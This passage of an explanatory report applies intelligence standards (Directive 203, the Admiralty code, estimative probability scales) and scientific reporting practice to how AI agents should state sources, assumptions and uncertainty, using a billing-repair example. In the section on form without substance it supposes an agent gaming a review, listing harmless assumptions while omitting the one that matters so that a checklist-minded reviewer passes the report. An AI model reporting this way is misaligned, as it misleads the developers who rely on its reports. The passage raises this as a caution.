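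The directive also covers sources that can change or disappear. If an analyst relies on a web page, a telephone call or a chat session, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Online documentation can change or disappear too, so an agent could save a copy as it reads. The directive also bars analysts from adding background references solely to show how much research they did. A similar rule would stop an agent from padding its report with links to pages that support none of its claims.

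Neither directive covers how to cite the output of an AI tool. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides for intelligence practitioners, a supplementary standard that ODNI reissued in December 2024 covers this for work with public and commercial data. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that ODNI gave the growing usefulness of AI as one reason for the new rules.

### The Admiralty code

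The Admiralty code condenses a written description into two characters, so that an analyst who may have hundreds of incoming reports can sort them faster. The person who passes on a raw report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the information. British naval intelligence developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
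|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible, with confirmation from other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable, and in conflict with earlier information |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's past reporting. A new source receives an F, but *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes that this does not necessarily mean the source is untrustworthy. The number applies only to the item being graded. If an agent found a forum post by a stranger saying that the payment timestamps were in UTC, the source would get an F. If the agent then checked the claim against several real payments and found it correct, the grade would be F1, which means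 confirmed information from a source with no record.

The main argument for the code is that it grades the source and the information separately. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from pangearesearch, gives the example of a report graded B2. Before reading it, an analyst knows that the source has a strong record, that the information fits other reporting and that nobody has independently confirmed it. A single "quality" score would lose most of that. The grades F and 6 are also useful because they let the grader admit to knowing nothing instead of choosing the middle of the scale.

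The letters look more objective than they are. A B source has provided valid information "most of the time" and a C source has provided it "in the past", with no figure to separate them. One officer might give a B to a source that is right 60% of the time, and another only to a source that is right 90% of the time, but the analyst who receives the report sees the same letter. Irwin and Mandel criticised the imprecision of these criteria in 2019. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes the letter as a reflection of the officer's own trusting attitude towards the source's honesty.

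Graders also consider how a grade will make them look. Most sources reportedly receive B2, which Irwin and Mandel suggest is the safest grade to assign because it marks the information as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical.

Graders also don't keep the two ratings separate, although the code requires it. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace found that graders mostly assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A study ten years later suggested that graders use the source's reliability as a clue to whether the information is true. The number adds little information if the letter largely determines it.

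### How analysts read the code

Readers of the code are inconsistent too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains pairs of reports with different grades, each about a possible attack on a camp, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. The captains also assigned a probability to each grade. In a third of cases, a captain's two answers conflicted. A captain might choose the camp with the A3 report over the one with the C1 report, then give C1 an equal or higher probability.

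Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades without any report attached and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, in both groups and to a similar extent. On average, then, readers understand the grades as intended, and they seem to need little training to do so.

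The ratings were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Analysts rated E1, confirmed information from an unreliable source, as more likely to be accurate than A5, improbable information from a completely reliable source. But they rated A5 as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information, not the source. They were not significantly more likely to use one than the other. Confirmed information is usually useful whoever supplied it, so a label that leads readers to think about trust may distract them from the better evidence.

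The researchers also asked for some of the ratings twice, to see whether conflicting grades made people less consistent. Mandel and colleagues had reported such an effect in 2023, from small samples of analysts. The effect disappeared in both the new data and the 2023 data when Kelly and colleagues measured inconsistency differently. The old measure favoured ratings near the ends of the scale, which people tend to give to matching grades such as A1 and E5. The new measure mildly penalises those ratings. When the researchers compared only grades that people rated near the middle, C3 was rated more consistently than E1 but not significantly more consistently than A5. They consider the question open. Real analysts would also have the report itself to read, which could change how they weigh the grade.

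One possible improvement is a smaller grid proposed by Icard, which has three grades for the honesty of the source and three for the truth of the content, and describes each of the nine combinations in words. Readers would no longer have to work out what A5 means, but Kelly and colleagues note that researchers have not yet compared such a grid with the existing code.

An agent would find the number easier to assign than the letter. It can often test a piece of information, as with the timestamps, but a model that starts each task afresh has no record of which websites and manuals were right before. Without that record, it should give most of what it reads an F. The software around the model could keep a record by noting each time a later check confirmed or contradicted a source.

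### Confidence levels and probabilities

An analyst can have an excellent source and still be unsure what will happen, so Standard 2 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. Analysts express likelihood by choosing from seven steps, each with a set percentage range. They can also give a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, which is narrower than confidence in the ordinary sense because it rates only the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment.

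Two estimates can give the same probability but have different confidence levels. Suppose a laboratory has tossed one coin 10,000 times and found it fair. A second coin is visibly bent, and nobody has tossed it or knows which side the bend favours. The best estimate for heads is 50% for both coins, but the confidence level would be high for the first and low for the second. Twenty more tosses would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a great deal.

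Directive 203 prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may merge the two into a single impression of certainty. In an invented example that follows the rule, an analyst first writes that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then writes in a second sentence that confidence in this judgment is moderate, and why. Senior readers had complained about confusing statements, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts to separate confidence from likelihood in the most important reports. The 2015 directive extended the rule.

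Separate sentences did not end the confusion. A 2019 study from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released, found that the directive had never defined confidence levels. The 2015 text mentions factors that confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but does not define the difference between moderate and high. Most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed on the criteria. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies could therefore assign different levels to the same evidence, and a reader would not know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about what the levels meant.

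The researchers also noticed an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most reports. Like B2, a middling label is hard to criticise, and readers learn little from it if nearly every report has it. Agents could easily develop the same habit, since "moderate confidence" is almost never plainly wrong.

A deeper problem is that the two scales are not fully independent. As an example of nonsense, the study gives a statement that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, followed by a statement that confidence in this is low. An analyst with weak evidence has no grounds for saying "almost certainly". Kelly and colleagues make the same point with numbers, arguing that a probability of 99% leaves too little room for error to be compatible with low confidence. They cite a study by Irwin and Mandel in which both analysts and laypeople treated probability and confidence as related. That seems reasonable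 given how the concepts work, and a directive is unlikely to stop them from doing it.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows what can go wrong when officials confuse probability with confidence. In spring 2011, officials debated whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and their estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single estimate. They think confidence is most useful when it shows how far new information might move that estimate, which matters to someone deciding whether to act now or wait and collect more.

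Friedman and Zeckhauser later divided confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. In survey experiments with 223 national security officials, reported in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), they found that each part had its own effect on how the officials evaluated high-stakes decisions. A single word such as "moderate" cannot show which of the three parts is weak.

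The university's researchers offered four options without choosing between them: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave things alone. An agent may only need to keep the explanation that follows the level. Suppose the company with the billing service keeps its code in five repositories, or separate stores, and the agent could open only two. For claim 4, it could write: "It is likely that no other service calls this function. My confidence in this is low, because I could search only two of the five repositories." The explanation shows the developer that a further search might change the answer and where to run it, so the words "low confidence" add little.

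### Information, assumption and judgment

Standard 3 of Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Judgments are conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument, meaning that the argument fails without it, or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They don't have to list every other assumption. For each one they state, they should explain how their judgments would be affected if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change those judgments.

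In the billing report, the test result (claim 1) and the manual's statement (claim 3) are information, and the diagnosis (claim 2) is a judgment. Claim 5, about month-end speed, is an assumption that anyone who releases the repair before month-end relies on.

Claim 4, that no other service calls the function, is a judgment too. But the safety of the repair depends on it, so it also works as a linchpin. Suppose that the refund service does call the function, and that its programmers long ago noticed the late dates and wrote code to move them back by a day. Once the agent has repaired the function, that code will move correct dates back as well, and refunds will go out dated a day early. The original report gives the developer no hint of this. A version that followed standard 3 might read:

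> Information: I ran all 214 tests and they passed. No test covers a payment after 7 p.m. The payment provider's manual gives the timestamps as UTC.
>
> Judgment: The fault very likely came from a time-zone conversion, because every wrong date in the log belongs to a payment made after 7 p.m. in New York.
>
> Judgment on which the repair depends: It is likely that no other service calls the function I changed. My confidence is low, because I could search only two of the five repositories. If the refund service calls the function, its dates will change too.
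>
> Assumption: Month-end billing will not slow down. I did not measure it. If this is wrong, the run may not finish overnight.

This is about three times as long as the original, which is a real drawback when developers skim. Most of the added words cover what the agent could not check and what would happen if it were wrong, which the developer could not have learned from the original. The linchpin test limits the length by leaving out assumptions the agent would normally have no reason to mention, such as that its clock is right or that the test program works.

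Written assumptions remain useful after the task is over. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that people need to recognise the assumptions behind an analysis to know when to review it. If the company builds a new service next year that calls the repaired function, a developer who finds the report will see that its third paragraph no longer holds.

Information and judgment are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Raw intelligence reports can contain assessments as well as facts, so what one analyst files as information may be someone else's judgment. Similarly, if one agent writes "The fault came from a time-zone conversion", that is a judgment, but a second agent may pass it on as information it received. To avoid this, the second agent would need to copy the label along with the claim.

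Analysts can also leave out an assumption because they never noticed making it. Standard 4, on alternatives, can help somewhat. An agent that asked what else happens at 7 p.m. might realise it had assumed that no nightly job starts then.

### Following the form without the substance

Reviewers grade samples of finished reports against the standards, and there is some evidence that analysts have learned to meet them. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, quotes Cardillo's 2010 statement that reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency had steadily improved by this measure. The grades leave out standard 8, accuracy, because it is hard to determine. The improvement therefore shows that analysts described their sources and reasoning better, but it doesn't show that they were right more often. Mark Lowenthal, whom Riehle also cites, argues that the standards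 can't guarantee accurate analysis but do help analysts avoid pitfalls.

Critics worry about the effects of making analysts write to a checklist. Josh Kerbel argues that standards can take the place of quality and discourage the creative thinking that complex problems need. Van Gelder warns of a "box-ticking" approach, in which a tired reviewer looks for superficial signs that an analyst has complied. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, shares the fear that the standards could become a bureaucratic performance, but its author wants to extend them by having analysts describe the data that went into an AI tool, keep a record of the prompts and explain their choice of model.

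Box-ticking would be even easier for an agent, which can reproduce the four headings of the rewritten billing report after seeing them once. It could list true, harmless assumptions, such as that the clock was right and that the test program worked, and leave out month-end billing. A reviewer who checked only for a paragraph marked "Assumption" would pass the report.

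## Words and numbers for probability

In the billing report rewritten to follow Directive 203, the agent described a time-zone fault as "very likely" and said it was "likely" that no other service called the repaired function. Both are estimative terms, words for probability that a standard ties to a numerical range. The directive puts "likely" at 55 to 80%, but a developer who has never seen the directive has to guess the range. In 1951, American intelligence officers found that such guesses can differ widely.

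### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, an official estimate said that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked a few days later what odds the board had had in mind. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

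Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of fixed meanings for probability phrases. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. On their second attempt they started from the numbers and used five levels: almost certain (93 ± 6%), probable (75 ± 12%), chances about even (50 ± 10%), probably not (30 ± 10%) and almost certainly not (7 ± 5%). They reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, and ruled out strengthening it, as in "serious possibility".

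Kent eventually gave up on printing the table in every National Intelligence Estimate, the series that included the Yugoslav report. He partly blamed colleagues he called "poets", who thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. He called his own side the "mathematicians". He admitted that the poets had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

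### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, did adopt the table. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes Kent's recollection that under General Daniel Graham the agency printed the table inside the cover of its estimates and used the terms strictly. But Graham and another general, Samuel Wilson, were frustrated with the wording of most intelligence reports and thought analysts should be able to use numbers, as weather forecasters did. From January 1976, some of the agency's reports gave a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources.

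The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the information, but few found the letters very useful. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all the major judgments in one of its main series of reports. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer.

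Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended, but thinks one of the most important causes was the departure of its main supporters. Some analysts also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, recalled that some analysts had too little training and that the agency did not consistently track whether judgments turned out right. The survey could not show whether they were right either. The minority of readers who replied found the numbers convincing, but they might have done so even if the numbers were poor. By January 2015 the agency had reversed its position and told analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood, in a memorandum quoted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

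### The American, British and NATO scales

Directive 203, issued in the same month, has two sets of terms for its seven levels of probability. ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets and requires a disclaimer from those who do. The British government's intelligence assessment profession also uses seven levels, with approximate ranges, while NATO's 2016 standard has five.

| Directive 203 range | Directive 203 terms | British scale | NATO scale |
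|---|---|---|---|
| 01–05% | Almost no chance; remote | Remote chance, 0–5% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |
| 05–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | |
| 20–45% | Unlikely; improbable | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| 55–80% | Likely; probable | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 60–90% |
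| 80–95% | Very likely; highly probable | Highly likely, 80–90% | Highly likely, over 90% |
| 95–99% | Almost certain; nearly certain | Almost certain, 95–100% | |

For a probability of 85%, an American analyst would write "very likely", a British one "highly likely" and a NATO one "likely". An American reading the NATO report might assume that the author meant 80% at most. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for 78%. Adjacent ranges on the American scale share an endpoint, so 80% counts as both "likely" and "very likely".

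Software developers may also need finer steps at the extremes. Directive 203 has a single term, "almost no chance", for everything from 1 to 5%. If the billing service issues 100,000 invoices a month, a 1% chance of error on each one means about a thousand wrong invoices, and a 5% chance means about five thousand.

### Whether readers take the words as defined

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how well ordinary readers follow the American scale. They showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. Others could click on a link to the full scale, see the range by moving the mouse over the term, or read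 the range in brackets in the sentence.

The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official range of 5 to 20%. Together the two ranges span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this penalises precise readers. Someone who reads "likely" as 60 to 75% is within the official range but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data using the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one. They also dropped answers in which the lowest estimate exceeded the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had kept those answers and reordered the estimates.

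| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 60% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The scores rose, but again only the brackets made a large difference. One reason is that many readers never looked at the scale. Just 47% of those given a link to it ever clicked on it. If an agent writes "likely" and links to a page of definitions, many developers in a hurry probably won't open it either.

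The word may be unnecessary when the range is already in brackets. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports another experiment, in which 1,202 people saw a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The forecast gave the NATO term, the NATO range or both. Among participants who had first seen the full NATO scale, overlap with the official range was 40% for the word alone, 72% for both and 75% for the range alone. The last two figures did not differ significantly.

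Readers who saw only a word gave median best estimates close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", and nearly a quarter of them answered exactly 50%. The scenario's mention of "half" the civilians may have prompted that answer, but readers who saw a numerical range had the same scenario and rarely answered 50%. Mandel and Irwin suspect that about one person in ten has trouble translating such words into numbers.

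### Scales based on ordinary usage

An organisation could define its terms by what people already take them to mean, instead of teaching readers official meanings. Ho and colleagues did this in 2015 with a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts, and checked the result with a British group. They used the analysts' interpretations of each term to find how well different probabilities fitted it, and set the boundary between neighbouring terms where both fitted equally well. They concluded that the analysts' understanding of the terms did not match the official scales.

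Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public and found a better match. People agreed almost perfectly with Directive 203 on "roughly even chance", but less well on "likely" and "unlikely". Their average best estimate for "likely" was 75%, near the top of the official range. They also read the extreme terms as less extreme than the directive defines them.

This last result is a problem for any scale built on ordinary usage. If the average reader takes "almost no chance" to mean a probability well above one in a hundred, the scale has no term for a one-in-a-hundred event, and someone has to assign that meaning to a term or write the number. The averages also hide the disagreement between individuals that troubled Kent, so a scale based on them would suit the typical reader better but still give many readers the wrong range.

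### What numbers do to readers and writers

Critics have long warned that stating probabilities as percentages makes shaky judgments look scientific and so encourages officials to take risks. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. Some saw the probabilities in the words of Directive 203 and others saw them as percentages.

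The percentages made people more cautious. Online participants' support was 0.45 points lower on average with percentages than with words. Among 199 officials who read one version of the hostage scenario, support was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words. Their support for waiting for more information was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. But in the main group of 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, support was only 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

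The words and numbers may also have meant different things to readers. Where one group of the 199 officials read "likely", the other read "65%", but people in Wintle's study put "likely" at about 73 to 75%. Officials who saw the word may therefore have imagined better odds. This would fit another finding, that the difference in support was largest in the middling versions of the scenarios, where the hostage story used "likely".

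In another experiment, participants made their own probability estimates, for instance of whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who wrote percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from the seven terms, especially if they were already poor estimators. Friedman and colleagues had suggested in advance that this might happen because a writer who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 90 or 95%, while "very likely" covers anything down to 80%. People can also type "100%", but none of the seven terms expresses certainty. The researchers think training may correct the bias.

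### The case for words and the case for numbers

Words are easier to write than numbers, and numbers suggest that someone has measured something. A Canadian intelligence unit met resistance for this reason when it added scores to its probability terms between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes, who promoted the scores, reported that people got used to them and paid more attention to the judgments.

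Vague words can also help a writer persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) found that incentives to persuade made experts and members of the public 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers, and that their readers were persuaded. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. Under Directive 203, "Month-end billing is unlikely to slow down" and "There is a 30% chance that month-end billing will slow down" could express the same estimate, but the first sounds like permission to release the repair and the second sounds like a reason to time a run first.

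The strongest argument for numbers is that people can check them. If an agent gives 70% to a hundred claims and only 40 turn out true, its numbers are too high. An agent that writes "likely" a hundred times can be just as wrong, but a reader cannot tell by how much unless the word has a fixed scale. People may find words easier to write, but that matters little for an agent, which can produce both without effort. False precision matters more, because an agent can write "73%" just as easily. A rounded figure or a short range, with the reason for it, would avoid most of that problem. Training can make an agent's figures match its results more closely, but only if the agent states figures that someone can check.

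### How language models translate the words

Models learned these words from human writing, so one might expect them to interpret the words as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate each of eleven expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models generally put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Kent had noticed that people use this word both for anything that isn't ruled out and for fairly low odds, and later surveys found the same split. An agent should probably avoid the word.

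Most of the models also gave higher numbers than people to "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model calls a risk "unlikely" when people would use a word for a higher probability, readers will underestimate the risk. The inflation may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference was weak. Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not remove the inflation, and it led to confused answers from a few. One small model, GPT-5.4-nano, sometimes gave 50 or even 90 for "impossible" after reasoning about it.

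Petridis and colleagues also tested each model's consistency. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The error is the distance between the two numbers. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model would have some error if it used only a few numbers. With *k* evenly spaced values, each covers a stretch of the scale 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from its middle is a quarter of that width, or 25/*k*.

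| Model | Distinct numbers it gave | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The larger models lost only a few points in the exchange, but Mistral-7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance. This matters for teams of agents, where a large model may give routine work to smaller, cheaper models and then rely on the words in their reports.

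Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how well models use expressions of uncertainty in their own answers, which is different from how well they interpret them. They had models answer exam-style questions using such expressions, then fitted a score to each expression so that the scores predicted as well as possible which answers were right. An expression gets a high score if the answers that contain it are usually correct. The researchers compared these scores with how people interpreted expressions of uncertainty in earlier studies, which covered 115 expressions with an average of 336 ratings each.

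| Expression | Human reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o's science answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

On these figures, a person who saw "very likely" would expect the answer to be right about 85% of the time, but the fitted score was only 0.355. "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "almost certain". However, the individual scores may be unreliable. "Likely" has a score of exactly zero, and two other phrases have the same score as "very likely", which suggests that the model used some expressions too rarely for a stable estimate. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the scores come from one set of science questions.

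The broader finding is better supported. On a set of school mathematics problems, human readings of the probability words were worse than guessing at separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones. Scores fitted to the model's own results did better. Scores fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, so models share some habits. But a dictionary of human meanings would not be enough to interpret what a particular agent writes.

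### When one model writes "likely" and another reads it

Suppose a subordinate agent searches the company's code and estimates a 58% chance that no other service calls the repaired function. It reports this as "likely". The agent in charge takes "likely" to mean 75% and passes that figure to the developer. Each step looks reasonable, but the developer now has a figure that no evidence supports.

The reader's own beliefs can distort the figure further. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belem and others, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they believe the statement it accompanies. People do this too, but much less. If the agent in charge already thinks the repair is safe, it may take "likely" to mean a higher probability than the subordinate intended, and so mistake its own opinion for new evidence.

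Verbal probabilities can also make readers overconfident when they combine several reports. *Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2019) found that people usually average two forecasts of 60%, but tend to conclude that an event is "very likely" after hearing "likely" twice. Two reports do justify more confidence if they rest on separate evidence. If two subordinate agents diagnosed a time-zone fault from the same log, the second report adds little.

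Agents could avoid much of this by giving each other numbers with the evidence behind them, and copying both unchanged. An agent in charge that receives "58%, from a search of two of the five repositories" has nothing to translate, and can see when two estimates come from the same search.

### Three likely steps

The safety of the billing repair depends on several claims at once. The diagnosis has to be right, no other service may call the function, and the month-end run has to finish on time. Suppose that the agent calls each of these "likely" and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the odds of the others. The chance that all three hold is then the product of their probabilities:

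*P*(all three) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

If each claim is at the bottom of the American range for "likely", the combined probability is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, which is "very unlikely" on the same scale. If each is at the top, it is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 51%, which is a roughly even chance. The combined probability of three "likely" claims is therefore never "likely" on this scale. On the NATO scale, it could be anywhere from 22 to 73%.

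Few readers will work out a combined probability from the words. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) note in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that experts often have to combine several verbal estimates, although nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with words. A developer who sees "likely" three times may well conclude that the repair is likely to be safe.

The more steps a task has, the lower the chance that all of them are right. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. An agent should therefore give a separate estimate for the overall result.

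Multiplying the percentages is wrong if the claims are connected. If all three depended on the same page of a manual, for instance, they might be right or wrong together, and the chance that all hold could be almost as high as the chance that a single claim does. The agent needs to say which claims share evidence, because the percentages alone do not show it.

### Which billing claims suit a probability

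Kent's essay opens with a briefing on an aerial photograph. The officer states as fact that there is an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The officer then calls it "almost certainly" military because of the aircraft and buildings, and says its owners will "possibly" lengthen the runway, though they may not have decided yet. The billing claims differ in much the same way.

Like the runway, the test run in claim 1 is a matter of fact, and the execution record shows whether it happened. "I am 99% sure that all 214 tests pass" would be worse than a pointer to the output, because it asks the developer to trust the agent about something they could look up. A probability is better suited to whether the repaired code will date every invoice correctly, which the tests can't settle if none of them covers a late-evening payment.

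The diagnosis in claim 2 is like the military airfield example in that there is a true answer and the log is good but indirect evidence for it. The developer can see from "about 90%" how much doubt remains. A probability also suits claim 4, that no other service calls the function, as long as the agent names the repositories it could not search.

For claim 3, the developer needs a link to the page that gives the timestamps as UTC. An estimate of how likely the page is to be right would be reasonable, but checking the page against a few real payments would take minutes and make the estimate largely unnecessary.

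Claim 5 is most like the longer runway. The agent measured nothing, so any percentage for month-end speed would be a guess. "Will not slow down" is also too vague to score later, since a run one second longer would make it false. If the agent knew how long earlier runs had taken, it could give a useful probability for "the run will finish before 6 a.m." Until then, "not measured" is the better label.

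## Methods, limitations and certainty ratings in science

The agent in the billing example never timed a month-end run, so the accurate label for claim 5 was "not measured". Scientists describe what they measured in a methods section and what they didn't in a limitations section. Some also register a plan before they begin, and panels that review many studies grade the evidence as a whole. These practices take more words than a suffix or an estimative term. Researchers have counted and tested several of them across thousands of papers, so it is fairly clear where they fail.

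### Methods sections and reporting checklists

A methods section describes what the researchers did in enough detail for others to repeat it. Readers also need that detail to judge the work, even if they never repeat it. If a paper on a painkiller doesn't mention whether patients knew which pill they were taking, readers can't tell how much of the relief came from expectation.

*All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) points out that a flawless study is easier to plan than to carry out. Readers rarely see the log books that would show what happened, and someone has to decide which departures from the plan are worth reporting. In one of the paper's examples, 29 of 1,000 blood samples waited 2% too long before refrigeration, which hardly matters. In another, a trial's drug contained a tenth of the intended active ingredient, which ruins the trial. Many cases fall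 in between. An AI agent's execution record already serves as a log book, but the agent still has to choose what to include in its report.

Journals have tried to improve methods sections with checklists. The ARRIVE guidelines, for example, list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers chose the number of animals. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested the checklist at the journal PLOS ONE. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to the usual process or to one in which the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page where each item appeared. Trained reviewers who did not know the group assignments then assessed the 672 accepted manuscripts.

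No paper in either group reported everything. The median paper covered 39.5% of the relevant items with the request and 36.8% without it. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept, including their food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. This item may have improved when others didn't because a laboratory can look up its lighting schedule after the experiment but can't report a sample-size calculation it never made.

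Authors who were asked for a checklist returned a completed one for 301 of 332 accepted papers, but nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues think this lack of checking is a likely reason for the poor result. They cite an earlier study of ten Nature journals, where reporting improved after the journals made a checklist mandatory at the first revision. A completed checklist from an agent would be equally weak evidence that its report contains what the list requires.

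The evidence on CONSORT, the corresponding checklist for randomised trials, is more favourable but weaker. *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* combines 50 studies covering 16,222 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed the checklist did better on 25 of 27 measures, seven of them significantly. The largest gain was for allocation concealment, which means preventing the person who enrols patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it. However, none of these studies assigned journals at random, and journals whose editors care about reporting may be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

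### How often authors state limitations

A limitations section lists reasons a result may fail, such as a small sample or patients who all came from one hospital. In 2007 John Ioannidis searched 400 articles from highly cited journals for the words "limitation", "caveat" and "caution". According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Insufficiently reported study flaws and limitations*, only 67 (17%) used any of these words about their own research.

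That figure is probably too low, because authors can describe a limitation without using any of the three words. Ter Riet and colleagues had pairs of reviewers read 300 biomedical papers from 2007, and the reviewers found at least one limitation in 73%. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, trained a language model to recognise limitations, and it found at least one in 90.4% of 11,988 trial reports from 2011 to 2020. When they checked a sample of the sentences the model had flagged, only 82% were real limitations. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 90.4%, although an earlier study of manual therapy trials gave almost the same figure. The 2007 papers and the later trial reports are too different to show how fast practice changed.

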